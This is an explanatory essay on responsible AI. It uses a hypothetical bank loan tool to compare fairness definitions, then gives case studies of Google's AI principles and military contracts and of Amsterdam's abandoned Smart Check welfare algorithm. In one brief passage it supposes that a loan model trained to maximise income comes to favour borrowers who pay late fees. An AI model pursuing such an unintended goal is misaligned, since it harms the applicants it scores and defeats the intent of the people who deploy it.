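# Responsible AI initiatives: how ethics, governance, risk management and safety fit together, and where programmes have failed

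## What responsible AI means and what its four parts do

Responsible AI refers to organised efforts to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) ethically, accountably and safely. Companies, hospitals, city governments and legislatures all make such efforts, such as publishing a list of principles, setting up a review board, passing a law that requires testing, or adopting a policy on when to hold back a new model. Most of the work falls into four parts. AI ethics means deciding which uses and effects of AI are right, fair or acceptable, and to whom. AI governance consists of the rules, roles and powers that determine who makes decisions about an AI system and who answers for it. Risk management means repeatedly identifying, measuring, reducing and monitoring possible harms. AI safety means keeping AI systems from causing serious harm through failure, misuse or the pursuit of unintended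 goals.

People use the term "responsible AI" loosely. *Unravelling Responsible AI* (Reyes-Cruz, Perez Vallejos and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 systematic reviews from 2013 to 2024, selected from 555 papers. Five never defined the term. Across the 12, writers used it as another name for ethical or trustworthy AI, as one item in a list with privacy and solidarity, or as the heading for the whole list. The word "responsible" had five senses: being answerable when something goes wrong, a company's duty to society, a set of recommended practices, sensible use by the public, and the motives that lead people to follow the recommendations. An organisation can do well in one sense and badly in another, for example by training its staff to use a system sensibly while leaving nobody answerable for the system's mistakes. Reyes-Cruz and colleagues suggest that "AI made responsibly" would be clearer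 because it places the responsibility with people.

AI ethics and AI safety took shape as separate fields from the mid-2010s, when organisations began to adopt AI systems. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), safety researchers started with alignment, the problem of getting a system to pursue the goals its makers intend. Critics said this technical focus sidelined the social effects of AI, and some safety researchers have since taken up governance and the study of whole systems. Ethics researchers and policymakers drew up high-level principles, and conferences on fairness and accountability became more prominent.

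### One loan tool, four kinds of work

For example, a bank might want a tool to sort loan applications. The tool would use records of past loans to estimate how likely each applicant is to default, and the bank would decline the applications it flags as risky.

The first ethical question is whether the bank should use such a tool at all. Some people will argue that applicants deserve a decision from a human being who can give reasons. If the bank goes ahead, it has to decide what counts as fair, which it can't do by calculation alone because definitions of fairness can conflict. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 applicants each. In the first group 800 people would repay a loan, and in the second 600 would, perhaps because wages there are lower. In both groups, the tool wrongly flags one in ten of the people who would repay and correctly flags seven in ten of those who would not. The bank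 then declines 220 people from the first group and 340 from the second. If fairness means that a creditworthy person runs the same risk of refusal in either group, the tool is fair. If it means that both groups get loans at the same rate, the tool is unfair, and the bank can fix that only by accepting different error rates for the two groups.

Ethics also covers cases in which nobody suffers a loss. Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) separate harms from wrongs in *Ethical risk for AI*. A reckless driver who hits nobody, for example, has done wrong without doing harm. A bank that refuses to tell a loan applicant why it turned her down may wrong her in the same way, even if she gets the money elsewhere the next day. Douglas and colleagues also ask who decides about a risk, who benefits from it and who is exposed to it. In the loan example, the bank decides and benefits, while the applicant bears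 the risk of a wrong refusal and has no say in it.

Governance determines who may approve the tool and who may stop it. The bank needs a committee that signs off on the launch, a named manager who owns the tool afterwards, someone with the power to switch it off, and an office that hears complaints from refused applicants. *Toward Effective AI Governance* (2025), which pools the findings of earlier reviews, lists committees, ethical oversight, compliance checks and a procedure for incidents, and divides the duties among industry bodies, the organisation and its technical teams. *Responsible AI* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2026) counts boards and audits as governance, along with less formal work such as staff training and conversations with affected groups.

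Risk managers at the bank ask what can go wrong, how often, how badly, and what to do about it. The European Union's AI Act similarly defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. In the second group of applicants, the tool wrongly flags 60 people (false positives). The severity of each error depends on the loan, since a refusal may delay the purchase of a sofa or cost a family its house. The bank can send borderline cases to a loan officer, offer an appeal and repeat the check every few months. Errors are hard to measure because the bank never learns whether the people it declined would have repaid. To find out, it would have to lend to a random sample of flagged applicants and wait to see whether they repay.

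Safety work concerns whether the tool behaves as intended when conditions are bad. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines safety as avoiding unintended harm despite uncertain inputs, goals, data or conditions, and assigns deliberate attacks to security. Many people use "safety" for both, and the bank needs both. The tool might make errors because a recession has made the old loan records a poor guide, or because applicants entered their yearly income in the box for monthly income. A broker might attack it by working out which answers raise the score and coaching clients to give them. Branch staff might misuse the scores to decide whom to hire. Training might also give the tool a goal that nobody intended. If the bank trains it to maximise income from loans, it may come to favour people who pay a lot of late fees.

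### Why each part needs the others

Suppose the bank's directors adopt the principle that the bank treats all applicants fairly, but give nobody the job of testing the tool for fairness, though the test would take an analyst perhaps a week. The developers assume that the compliance office has tested it, and the compliance office assumes that the developers did. Safety engineers call this the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a system that it becomes hard to say who is responsible for what it does. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a classification of risks for use in audits, treats this kind of gap as the main way real systems fail. It argues that systems discriminate because no process required anyone to check for fairness before launch, not because bias can't be fixed. The claim is based on auditors' experience rather than a count of incidents, but it fits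 the bank well.

A risk score used alone has a different weakness, because it does not show how much risk is acceptable. If the risk manager reports 60 wrongly flagged people per 1,000 applicants, the directors still have to decide whether that is too many. The bank can lower the number by flagging fewer people, but then it makes more bad loans and may pass the cost on to other borrowers as higher interest. Safety engineers face a formal version of the same decision. Ryan, Porter and colleagues explain in *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems* that the makers of a driverless car or a diagnostic system have to show that each risk is at least tolerable, for instance below a set likelihood and severity, and that they have reduced it as far as possible. Deciding what is tolerable is an ethical judgement about how much risk one group of people should bear for the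 benefit of another.

Suppose a tester finds that the tool's errors double when interest rates rise. If the tester can only file a report and the sales director sets the launch date, the tool still launches on schedule. Testing can keep a faulty tool out of use only if someone has the authority to block or suspend it. In safety-critical industries, a regulator or an independent assessor typically decides whether to approve a system after reviewing the manufacturer's safety case, a structured argument with evidence for each claim. *Enabling Responsible, Secure and Sustainable Healthcare AI* (2025) proposes a similar check within hospitals, a governance council that monitors an AI tool after launch and can suspend it.

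Badly designed authority can make matters worse by creating what Ryan and colleagues call a "liability sink", an operator who takes the blame for a system's output without the means to judge it. Their example is a doctor. The bank's equivalent is a loan officer who has 40 seconds per case, sees a score without reasons, and clicks "confirm".

### Stages, overlapping fields or rivals

There is less agreement about how the four parts relate in general. On one account they are stages of a single process: an organisation states its principles, appoints people to apply them, assesses the risks, tests the system, watches it in use and starts again. The hospital council works this way, asking whether the need for each proposal is clear, setting policy on data, requiring documentation and monitoring the result. The account is attractive because an organisation can use it to decide what to do next.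 Its weakness is in the transitions between stages. If each stage led smoothly to the next, people would probably complain less often about the principle-practice gap, the distance between an organisation's stated principles and what its staff and systems do. Organisations that follow this account may also be tempted to treat ethics as something they finish at the start.

A second account treats the parts as overlapping fields. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. Work on biased lending then counts as safety work, just as work on AI-assisted terrorism does. They contrast this definition with two narrower ones they find in use. Some researchers reserve "AI safety" for catastrophic risks from future systems, which excludes work on biased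 lending. Others treat it as a branch of safety engineering, which includes that work but excludes philosophical and legal work that uses no engineering methods.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that even a definition this broad leaves some ethical questions outside safety. Whether a bank should hold so much power over who gets credit is a question of legitimacy, which counting harms cannot settle. A refused applicant may be owed an explanation even if it prevents no future mistake. Compensating people the tool has already wronged is a matter of justice. This seems right, and it means that ethics and safety share the prevention of harm, while ethics also covers other questions. But the argument is about what the definition ought to be. Harding and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge that researchers often use a narrower one, and *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), which compares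 a collection of safety research with a collection of ethics research, found topics that appear in only one of them.

Other writers see work on AI's present harms and work on its future dangers as rivals for money and attention. In 2023 *Nature*'s editors urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today, an argument that *Big bang, low bar* examines. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, by contrast, told *Rolling Stone* that AI smarter than humans is a more serious threat than bias and discrimination.

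Evidence suggests that warnings of AI catastrophe do not distract the general public from AI's present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants. Participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, stressed its present effects on society, or stressed its benefits. They worried much more about present harms than about human extinction, and the catastrophe headlines did not displace those worries. But the dispute is largely about budgets and policy, and reactions to a few headlines are weak evidence of how those decisions are made.

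At ten AI conferences, safety research grew very fast between 2020 and 2025 without shrinking ethics research. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from these conferences and found that safety papers rose from 0.5% to 6.4% of the total. Ethics papers stayed between 5% and 7%, but their number rose from 318 to 1,213 because the conferences were growing. The study deliberately limited its definition of safety to highly capable systems and severe risks, and a broader definition would have produced a higher count.

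Silva's better argument for rivalry concerns company policy. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, publish frontier safety frameworks, which set out which model capabilities call for which safeguards. These frameworks cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, but most set no point at which the company must act on discrimination. Nvidia and Cohere are exceptions. Nvidia's framework sends "unlawful discrimination at scale" to an independent ethics committee. Companies will tend to assign fewer staff and tests to a harm they have no duty to act on, whatever the public thinks of it. The bank would have the same problem on a smaller scale. Its ideas about fairness and security may be compatible, but it has one testing budget, so time spent on fraudulent brokers leaves less for wrongful refusals.

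### Four questions for any programme

Frameworks for AI risk differ in what they protect, who has to act, by what means, and whether they examine a data set, a model, a complete system or a system in one particular use. The EU's AI Act protects health, safety and fundamental rights, and it counts tools that assess people's creditworthiness among its high-risk uses. Yet it lets most providers of high-risk systems assess themselves, and requires outside assessors mainly where AI is part of a regulated product such as a medical device. United States guidance to federal agencies, which the White House issued in 2024 and reissued in 2025, puts the duty on the agency that uses the AI and applies to each specific use. The 2024 version also told agencies to consult the people affected. The commitments that 15 companies made to the White House in 2023 were voluntary and not legally binding, and dealt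 largely with models. The companies promised to attack their own models in search of weaknesses, share information about dangers and guard the models against theft.

Supporters of model-level safeguards point out that they apply to every later use of the model. Critics answer that harm usually comes from the way a model, an organisation and its customers interact. The loan tool example gives the critics some support. The tool could pass every test on stored applications and still treat people badly, because hurried officers confirm each refusal and the appeals office never answers the phone. A useful review of a responsible AI programme therefore has to examine the organisation as well as the software, and four plain questions cover much of both.

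1. Was the purpose itself open to question? At the bank, somebody should have been able to conclude that it ought not to sort applicants like this at all. If the first meeting was already about how to do it fairly, nobody was.
2. Did anyone measure the right thing? The rate at which the tool predicts defaults is easy to measure. The number of creditworthy people it turns away is what matters to them, and the bank has to go out of its way to learn it.
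3. Who could say no? The answer should be a person or a body with the power to delay or withdraw the tool, and preferably one whose bonus does not depend on the launch.
4. Did anyone outside check? An outsider needs access to the tool and its records, and must be free to publish an unwelcome result.

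## Google's AI principles and its advisory council

Google published its AI principles in June 2018, earlier than most companies, and they included a short list of things it would not build. In 2019 it appointed an outside ethics council and dissolved it nine days later. In 2025 it deleted the list, and in 2026 it agreed to supply AI for the US military's classified work. Many critics would call this ethics washing, or using ethical language or advisory bodies to look responsible while changing little.

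### Project Maven and the list of exclusions

Google developed AI to analyse drone footage for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme. In April 2018 thousands of employees signed a petition asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the partnership, and dozens resigned the following month (Kelleher, 2018, *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*). Google then confirmed that it would not renew the contract. Its AI principles followed within days, according to AP.

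Google began with seven objectives. AI should benefit society, avoid unfair bias, be safe, answer to people, protect privacy, meet high scientific standards, and be available for uses that fit the other six. Google called these "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". It then named four kinds of AI that it would not design or deploy:

1. technologies likely to cause overall harm
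2. weapons, and other technologies whose principal purpose is to injure people or directly help others to do so
3. surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms
4. technologies meant for purposes that conflict with broadly accepted principles of human rights or international law

The list was narrower than it looks. Google would still go ahead with a technology that posed a material risk of harm if it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. The weapons exclusion depended on a technology's principal purpose, and did not clearly cover Maven. Software that analyses drone video is not itself a weapon, and whether it "directly" helps to injure anyone depends on what the people watching the video do next. Google also said that it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue, which fell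 short of what any employee who wanted it out of military work altogether was seeking.

### Who applied the principles

Google decided internally what counted as a principal purpose or a substantial benefit. By 2024 it described a process with four phases: research, design, govern and share. Risk assessment, testing and monitoring belonged to the last two.

According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), experts review AI launches against the company's standards. A forum at Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, approves the release of new models, and other forums review the applications that teams build on them. The UK AI Security Institute had early access to the Gemini 3 model for testing, and independent firms also assessed it. A separate council considers the long-term risks of very capable AI and makes recommendations. Its members come from Google's senior management and the board of its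 parent company, Alphabet.

These product reviews suit questions such as whether a model helps with cyberattacks. Whether to sell a finished model to an army is a different question, and outsiders can see much less of how Google answers it. The Intercept, a news site, had to sue the US government to obtain the contracts that Google and three other AI developers signed with the Pentagon in July 2025. It received more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted (Biddle, 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*).

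### The council that never met

Google announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, or ATEAC, on 26 March 2019. It was to consider the hardest questions that arose under the principles, such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning, and to offer "diverse perspectives to inform our work". Google's *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019) named eight members:

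- Alessandro Acquisti, an economist who studies privacy
- Bubacarr Bah, a mathematician
- De Kai, a researcher in language processing
- Dyan Gibbens, head of a start-up working on automation in energy and defence
- Joanna Bryson, a researcher in AI ethics
- Luciano Floridi, a philosopher
- William Burns, a former US deputy secretary of state
- Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank

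The council was to meet four times in 2019, and Google planned to publish a summary of the discussions. The council could only advise. Google did not promise to bring any particular project to the council, or to give reasons for ignoring its advice.

Opposition to the council began with James. Nearly 2,500 employees signed a petition to remove her over her views on LGBTQ people, immigrants and the environment, according to MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council*. A Bloomberg report in Time adds that one invitee declined within a week. Google ended the council on 4 April, explaining that "in the current environment, ATEAC can't function as we wanted" and promising to find other ways of getting outside opinions. The statement did not mention James or the petition.

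There was a case for appointing a conservative, because facial recognition affects people of every political view and a council drawn from one side might have carried little weight with the other. Jake Metcalf, one of the dozen experts whom MIT Technology Review asked what had gone wrong, thought Google had misjudged the balance. He thought politically marginal groups were likely to suffer the worst harms from automated decisions, and that Google had put "viewpoint diversity" ahead of that risk by choosing someone he considered openly hostile to transgender people.

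Other experts criticised the process. Irina Raicu pointed out that Google never explained its criteria for choosing members. Ellen Pao faulted the company for not telling every member who else would be on the council. Experts also disagreed about the remedy. The philosopher Patrick Lin wanted more trained ethicists, since the council had only one philosopher. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, wanted people at risk of harm to be paid to review products. Meg Leta Jones doubted that friendly advisers could do much, because sitting on an ethics board is nobody's main job, and preferred to strengthen a company's opponents.

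Sam Gregory objected that the group needed the authority to reject projects, and this seems the most serious objection. With better appointments, the council might have survived past April, but it would then have met every few months with no means of delaying a product. Evan Selinger traced the weakness to the principles themselves, which people inside and outside the industry had described as flexible enough for Google to avoid sacrificing any real growth. Enforcement was also poorly defined. Even a council with more power would have needed clearer rules to apply.

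### Google deletes the exclusions

Google's work for governments and armed forces grew while the exclusions were still in place. In 2021 Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion deal to provide cloud computing to the Israeli state. In December 2022 Google won a share of the Pentagon's $9 billion cloud contract, according to The Next Web.

Nimbus shows how hard it is to apply a rule about use to a general-purpose service. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that the contract barred both companies from shutting down their services in Israel or denying them to particular government bodies. A supplier that cannot cut off a customer has few ways to enforce limits on what the customer does. Google has said it does not aim this work at secret or very sensitive military tasks involving weapons or intelligence. But training materials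 leaked in 2022 showed that Israeli state bodies, including the Ministry of Defense, had access to tools for face detection and object tracking.

On 4 February 2025 Google replaced the 2018 principles with three broad tenets: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, explained the change in a blog post (2025). They wrote that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology that billions of people use, and that governments and standards bodies had published common frameworks that companies could follow. They also cited global competition for leadership in AI, and argued that democracies should lead and should work with companies that share their values to support national security.

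Google kept parts of the old list in softer form. It still promises to weigh benefits against risks and to stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. It dropped the outright exclusions of weapons and of surveillance that violates international norms, and instead promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" (quoted in Jersey Evening Post, 2025).

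The privacy group EPIC objected that the language was vague enough to allow military weapons and surveillance, and that Google had broken its promise. EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) notes that Google made that promise in response to the outcry over Maven. Senator Markey's office also called the new commitment vague in a letter to Google. AFP's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted that the change came a few weeks after Pichai attended President Trump's inauguration. The timing is suggestive but weak evidence of motive.

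Google's point about general-purpose technology has some merit. A model that drafts emails can also summarise intelligence reports, so asking for its principal purpose no longer gives a useful answer. That is a good reason to rewrite the exclusion around particular uses, such as choosing targets, but not to drop it. Competition explains why Google wants national security work, but not why a company that believes in democratic values would stop ruling out surveillance that violates international norms.

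### Military work in 2026

Google's July 2025 contract with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million and paid for prototypes of military AI tools. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform for its staff that ran on Google's Gemini. By June 2026 it had 1.5 million daily users (Constantin, 2026, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*). By the end of August, ChatGPT and Grok had joined the platform, and Google was no longer the sole supplier (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*).

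Classified work was the most disputed step. On 27 April 2026 more than 600 employees asked Pichai to refuse it. AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reports that over 20 of them were directors, senior directors or vice presidents. Google signed the deal at 4 p.m. that day, according to a person familiar with it cited in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026).

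Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026) describes a deal that allows the Pentagon to use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose". Under the reported terms, both parties agree that the system is not intended, and should not be used, for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But Google has no right to control or veto the government's lawful operational decisions, and it must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. The term on surveillance and weapons reads like an exclusion, but the others leave Google with little power to enforce it.

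Google defends the work by saying that providing its commercial models under industry-standard terms is a responsible way to support national security. It told staff in a memo that it "proudly" does such work, according to Fortune (2026). Refusing was known to have consequences, because the Pentagon had designated Anthropic, a rival developer, a supply-chain risk after it declined earlier in the year to remove its restrictions on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

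Several employees resigned. *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass* (Collins, 2026) reports the June departure of one of them, a director. Another was the safety researcher Alex Turner, who had drafted a framework of red lines and oversight for government contracts. Turner writes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that nobody evaluated the framework, and that Hassabis insisted after the signing that the company's AI principles "haven't changed". That may be true if Hassabis meant the 2025 version, because it no longer ruled out weapons.

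In October the researcher Andreas Kirsch, who had also resigned, told the BBC that Google seemed to have no veto over how the Pentagon uses its AI and limited visibility into it. A spokesperson replied that Google follows a consistent process for reviewing public-sector contracts, which includes checking them against its AI principles. Both statements are from the BBC report extracted in Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026). Both can be true, because a contract can pass a review against principles that exclude very little.

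Former staff can at least speak more freely. Google's employment contracts included a lifetime ban on criticising the company. Breese reports that the engineer Sofia Liguori resigned and spoke out anyway, and that afterwards, in November 2026, an executive told UK staff that Google would not enforce the clause against former employees.

### Ethics washing and ethics bashing

Tafani describes much of AI ethics as a distraction that helps technology companies avoid legal regulation, which is a strong version of the ethics-washing charge. On this view, the companies recast political questions as technical ones, then offer to regulate themselves where there should be laws.

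Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, accepts that companies have used the word "ethics" to support self-regulation and hands-off government. But she worries that critics overreact by equating ethics with the boards and schemes companies set up in its name, and so dismiss moral philosophy too. She calls this ethics bashing. Bietti sees moral philosophy as a way to question any practice, including self-regulation. Without it, critics would find it harder to explain what is wrong with a powerless ethics board.

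Much of what Google did fits the charge. The council had no power, and the exclusions did not stop the company from signing a contract that forbade it to cut off particular government users. Google deleted the exclusions when they stood in the way of work it wanted, while Pichai, who had announced them, was still chief executive. Google had also decided to withdraw from Maven before it published the principles, so the withdrawal can't be credited to them. The pressure to withdraw came from employees. Thousands protested in 2018 and Google gave way, but when about 600 protested in 2026, Google signed within hours. Current and former employees told Fortune that staff have lost much of their leverage.

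Tafani's claim that Google adopted the principles to keep legislators away is harder to establish. It calls for evidence such as lobbying records or internal memos. The same events fit a simpler explanation, that managers made a promise under pressure, perhaps sincerely, and dropped it when the pressure eased and the contracts grew.

The 2018 list did some good that a pure façade would not have. It named weapons and surveillance, so Google could not abandon it quietly, and EPIC objected the next day. Liguori could say that she had lost faith in the company "being true to its stated ethical values" because Google had stated some. This gives Bietti's side a practical argument, since outsiders and staff can hold a company to a specific promise, even one it made for show. The 2025 wording helps them much less, because people can argue indefinitely about whether oversight was "appropriate".

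Google's withdrawal did not end Maven. The Next Web reports that the Pentagon has since made a version supplied by Palantir a core military system. The withdrawal still met one of the protesting employees' demands, because they had objected to taking part in the project as well as to its potential harms.

Replacing company promises with law, as Tafani would prefer, does not solve the problem in this case. The April 2026 deal already limits the Pentagon to lawful purposes, but the government that buys the AI also strongly influences what the law permits, and few outsiders can check whether its use on classified networks is lawful.

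## Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare algorithm

Smart Check was an algorithm that the city of Amsterdam built to select welfare applications for investigation. The city started designing it in 2019, tried it on live applications in 2023 and abandoned it that November, because it treated groups unequally and worked no better than the staff it was meant to replace. Amsterdam had done much of what critics wanted from Google. It consulted people whom the system would affect, tested for bias, described the system in a public register and gave its code to journalists, so lack of effort does not explain the failure.

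### Earlier Dutch scandals

Dutch welfare offices were intrusive long before they used algorithms. In 1984 one office cut off the benefits of Albine Grumböck, a divorced mother of three, because a neighbour who worked there had secretly recorded visits from a male friend. She fought the decision in court and won. Until 2007, Amsterdam's policy was to visit every applicant at home. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) includes Grumböck's story. It is the main account of Smart Check and came out of a joint investigation by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw.

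In 2019 it emerged that the Dutch government had used an algorithm to draw up risk profiles of parents who claimed childcare benefits. Over six years, officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Many families fell into debt, and the government resigned in 2021.

In 2023, Lighthouse Reports found that an algorithm Rotterdam had used to rank welfare recipients for investigation was biased against women, parents and people whose first language was not Dutch. The ranking also took people's clothing into account, according to Lighthouse's *The Limits of Ethical AI*. Rotterdam's audit office had already pointed out that a data set can discriminate indirectly through its variables, as the government acknowledged in an answer to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. Yet the city told Lighthouse it had never run code to check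 whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. Rotterdam eventually suspended the system.

Amsterdam, too, had used a "Fraud Scorecard" that counted education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city and a former fraud investigator, said that Amsterdam had learned from these cases.

### How Smart Check worked

Under the existing procedure, a caseworker reads each welfare application and sends suspicious ones to investigators. The investigators can demand bank records, summon the applicant to city hall and, in some cases, visit the home unannounced. Payments may stop during the investigation. According to Bodaar's figures, more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing.

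Smart Check was meant to take over the caseworker's first screening, so that investigators would examine fewer people and find problems in a larger share of them. The city presented this as help for applicants, who have to pay back any benefits they receive in error. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the main aim as keeping vulnerable people out of debt. City staff projected the model would spare up to 125 residents from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

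The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations of welfare recipients. It learned which features of an application tended to go with a finding that the case had been worth investigating. It used 15 inputs, including a person's assets, earlier applications for benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes, which can indirectly reveal a person's ethnic background.

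Amsterdam chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that learns a separate effect for each input and adds the effects together. This lets people see how much, say, a third registered address raises the score. "Boosting" means that the model learns in many small steps, each correcting some of the remaining error. Smart Check turned the sum of the effects into a risk score and flagged every application that scored above 0.56.

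According to the city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the national Algorithm Register, when the algorithm flagged an application, one enforcement officer would check whether it really needed investigation, a second would investigate, and an official in another department would decide whether to grant or refuse it. The city also wrote work instructions and trained staff to guard against automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output too readily.

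Smart Check's weak point was its training data, which came from investigators' past conclusions. People can inspect a readable model to see which patterns it has learned, but this doesn't tell them whether those patterns represent the world fairly. The city admitted that its way of labelling cases left room for subjective judgement. Sennay Ghebreab, director of a University of Amsterdam AI laboratory that the city consulted, warned that such data carry historical bias into the model. If investigators had wrongly suspected one ethnic group more often, Smart Check could learn to associate that group with more errors.

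### Safeguards and the people who objected

The city carried out several impact assessments, which are written reviews of whom a system may affect and how, made before it is used. They covered data protection, human rights and the use of AI. The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. In May 2022 the city published *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), which attributes bias largely to models that base decisions on sensitive information such as age or gender. Smart Check did not use age or gender, but its first tests, carried out the same month, found that it was biased.

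The Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body of welfare recipients, advocates and others who spoke for them, opposed the plan. City staff first presented it to the council in autumn 2021. In response to the members' criticism, the developers used fewer variables and dropped age, but the members still objected after two more meetings. In March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should discontinue it. The council added that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so an algorithm that screened everyone was disproportionate.

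Paul de Koning, a consultant who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have agreed. He thought its members were too emotional about the benefits system and feared another scandal. He may have been right about their mood, but that does not answer the argument about proportion. A better answer is that Smart Check also looked for mistakes, which are more common than fraud. Even so, the rarer real problems are among applicants, the more blameless people an imperfect screen will flag for each problem it finds.

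The Participation Council had far more influence than Google's external council, but it could shape only the design and had no power over whether the project went ahead. The elected city council had little more power. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, learned of the plan only in March 2023, years after work had begun, and felt that officials were informing the council rather than asking it to decide.

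### Four ways to measure the same model

The city's tests of the first model showed heavy bias against migrants and men. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives percentages for applicants with and without Dutch nationality. The following numbers are those percentages applied to 1,000 people in each group.

| Per 1,000 applicants | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
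|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 530 | 346 |
| Flagged correctly | 354 | 209 |
| Flagged wrongly | 177 | 137 |
| Not flagged, but worth investigating | 243 | 261 |
| Not flagged, and not worth investigating | 226 | 393 |
| All who were worth investigating | 597 | 470 |

(Rounding explains why the non-Dutch flags add up to 531.)

The last three rows follow from the false positive rate, the share of people with nothing to investigate whom the model flags. For non-Dutch applicants the rate was 43.88%, so the 177 people wrongly flagged imply about 403 with nothing to investigate and 597 worth investigating. For Dutch applicants it was 25.86%, which gives about 530 with nothing to investigate and 470 worth investigating.

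As with the bank's loan tool, whether the model is fair depends on the measure. Statistical parity requires equal shares of flagged people, and the model flagged 53.04% of non-Dutch applicants and 34.58% of Dutch ones. New York City's law on bias audits of hiring tools uses a related measure, the impact ratio. The false positive share, which is the percentage of everyone in a group who was wrongly flagged, was 17.68% for non-Dutch applicants and 13.70% for Dutch ones. Non-Dutch applicants did worse on both measures and on the false positive rate.

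The result reverses under the false discovery rate, which is the share of flags that turn out to be wrong. This rate was 33.33% for non-Dutch applicants and 39.60% for Dutch applicants, so a Dutch applicant could complain that a flag against her rested on weaker grounds.

Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share. Officials reasoned that needless investigations do harm, and they wanted that harm to fall equally on every group. They rejected the false discovery rate because they thought it put too much weight on the efficiency of the model's predictions.

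The choice is defensible, but it understates the problem for applicants who have done nothing wrong. If the city had cut the number of wrongly flagged non-Dutch people from 177 to 137 per 1,000, the same as for Dutch people, the algorithm would have been perfectly fair by the city's measure. But those 137 would have come from 403 blameless applicants in the non-Dutch group and 530 in the Dutch group, so a blameless non-Dutch applicant would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a blameless Dutch applicant.

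A poor model can also do well on several fairness measures. If Smart Check had flagged 346 people in each group, 137 of them wrongly, the groups would have matched on statistical parity, false positive share and false discovery rate. But it would have flagged 35% of the non-Dutch applicants who were worth investigating and 34% of those who were not, which is little better than choosing among them at random.

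### What the impossibility theorem rules out

The two groups had different underlying rates, about 60% and 47%. Both are far above the roughly 7% of people whom staff flagged in ordinary work, so they describe the test sample, not welfare applicants in general. When underlying rates differ, an imperfect model cannot be fair in every sense at once. Two papers proved versions of this result during a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. ProPublica, a news organisation, had shown that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. The company behind COMPAS replied, also correctly, that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups.

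Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, consider any method that sorts people from two groups by risk and gives each person a score between 0 and 1. They set three conditions:

1. Within each group, the scores are accurate as probabilities. Of the people who score 0.3, for example, 30% have the property that the score is meant to predict.
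2. Among people who do not have the property, the average score is the same in both groups.
3. Among people who do have it, the average score is also the same in both groups.

Under the theorem, a method can meet all three conditions only if the available data allow perfect prediction or the two groups have equal underlying rates. Even nearly meeting them requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal rates. The result holds for any way of assigning scores, so it also applies to scores assigned by a panel of experienced caseworkers.

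Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proves a version for yes-or-no flags, which is closer to Smart Check. Let *p* be the share of a group that is worth investigating, *PPV* (positive predictive value) the share of flags that are correct, *FNR* the share of worthwhile cases that the model misses, and *FPR* the false positive rate. Then, in each group,

FPR = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR).

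If two groups have the same PPV but a different *p*, the equation cannot give both of them the same FPR and the same FNR. (The exceptions are extreme, such as a tool whose flags are never wrong.)

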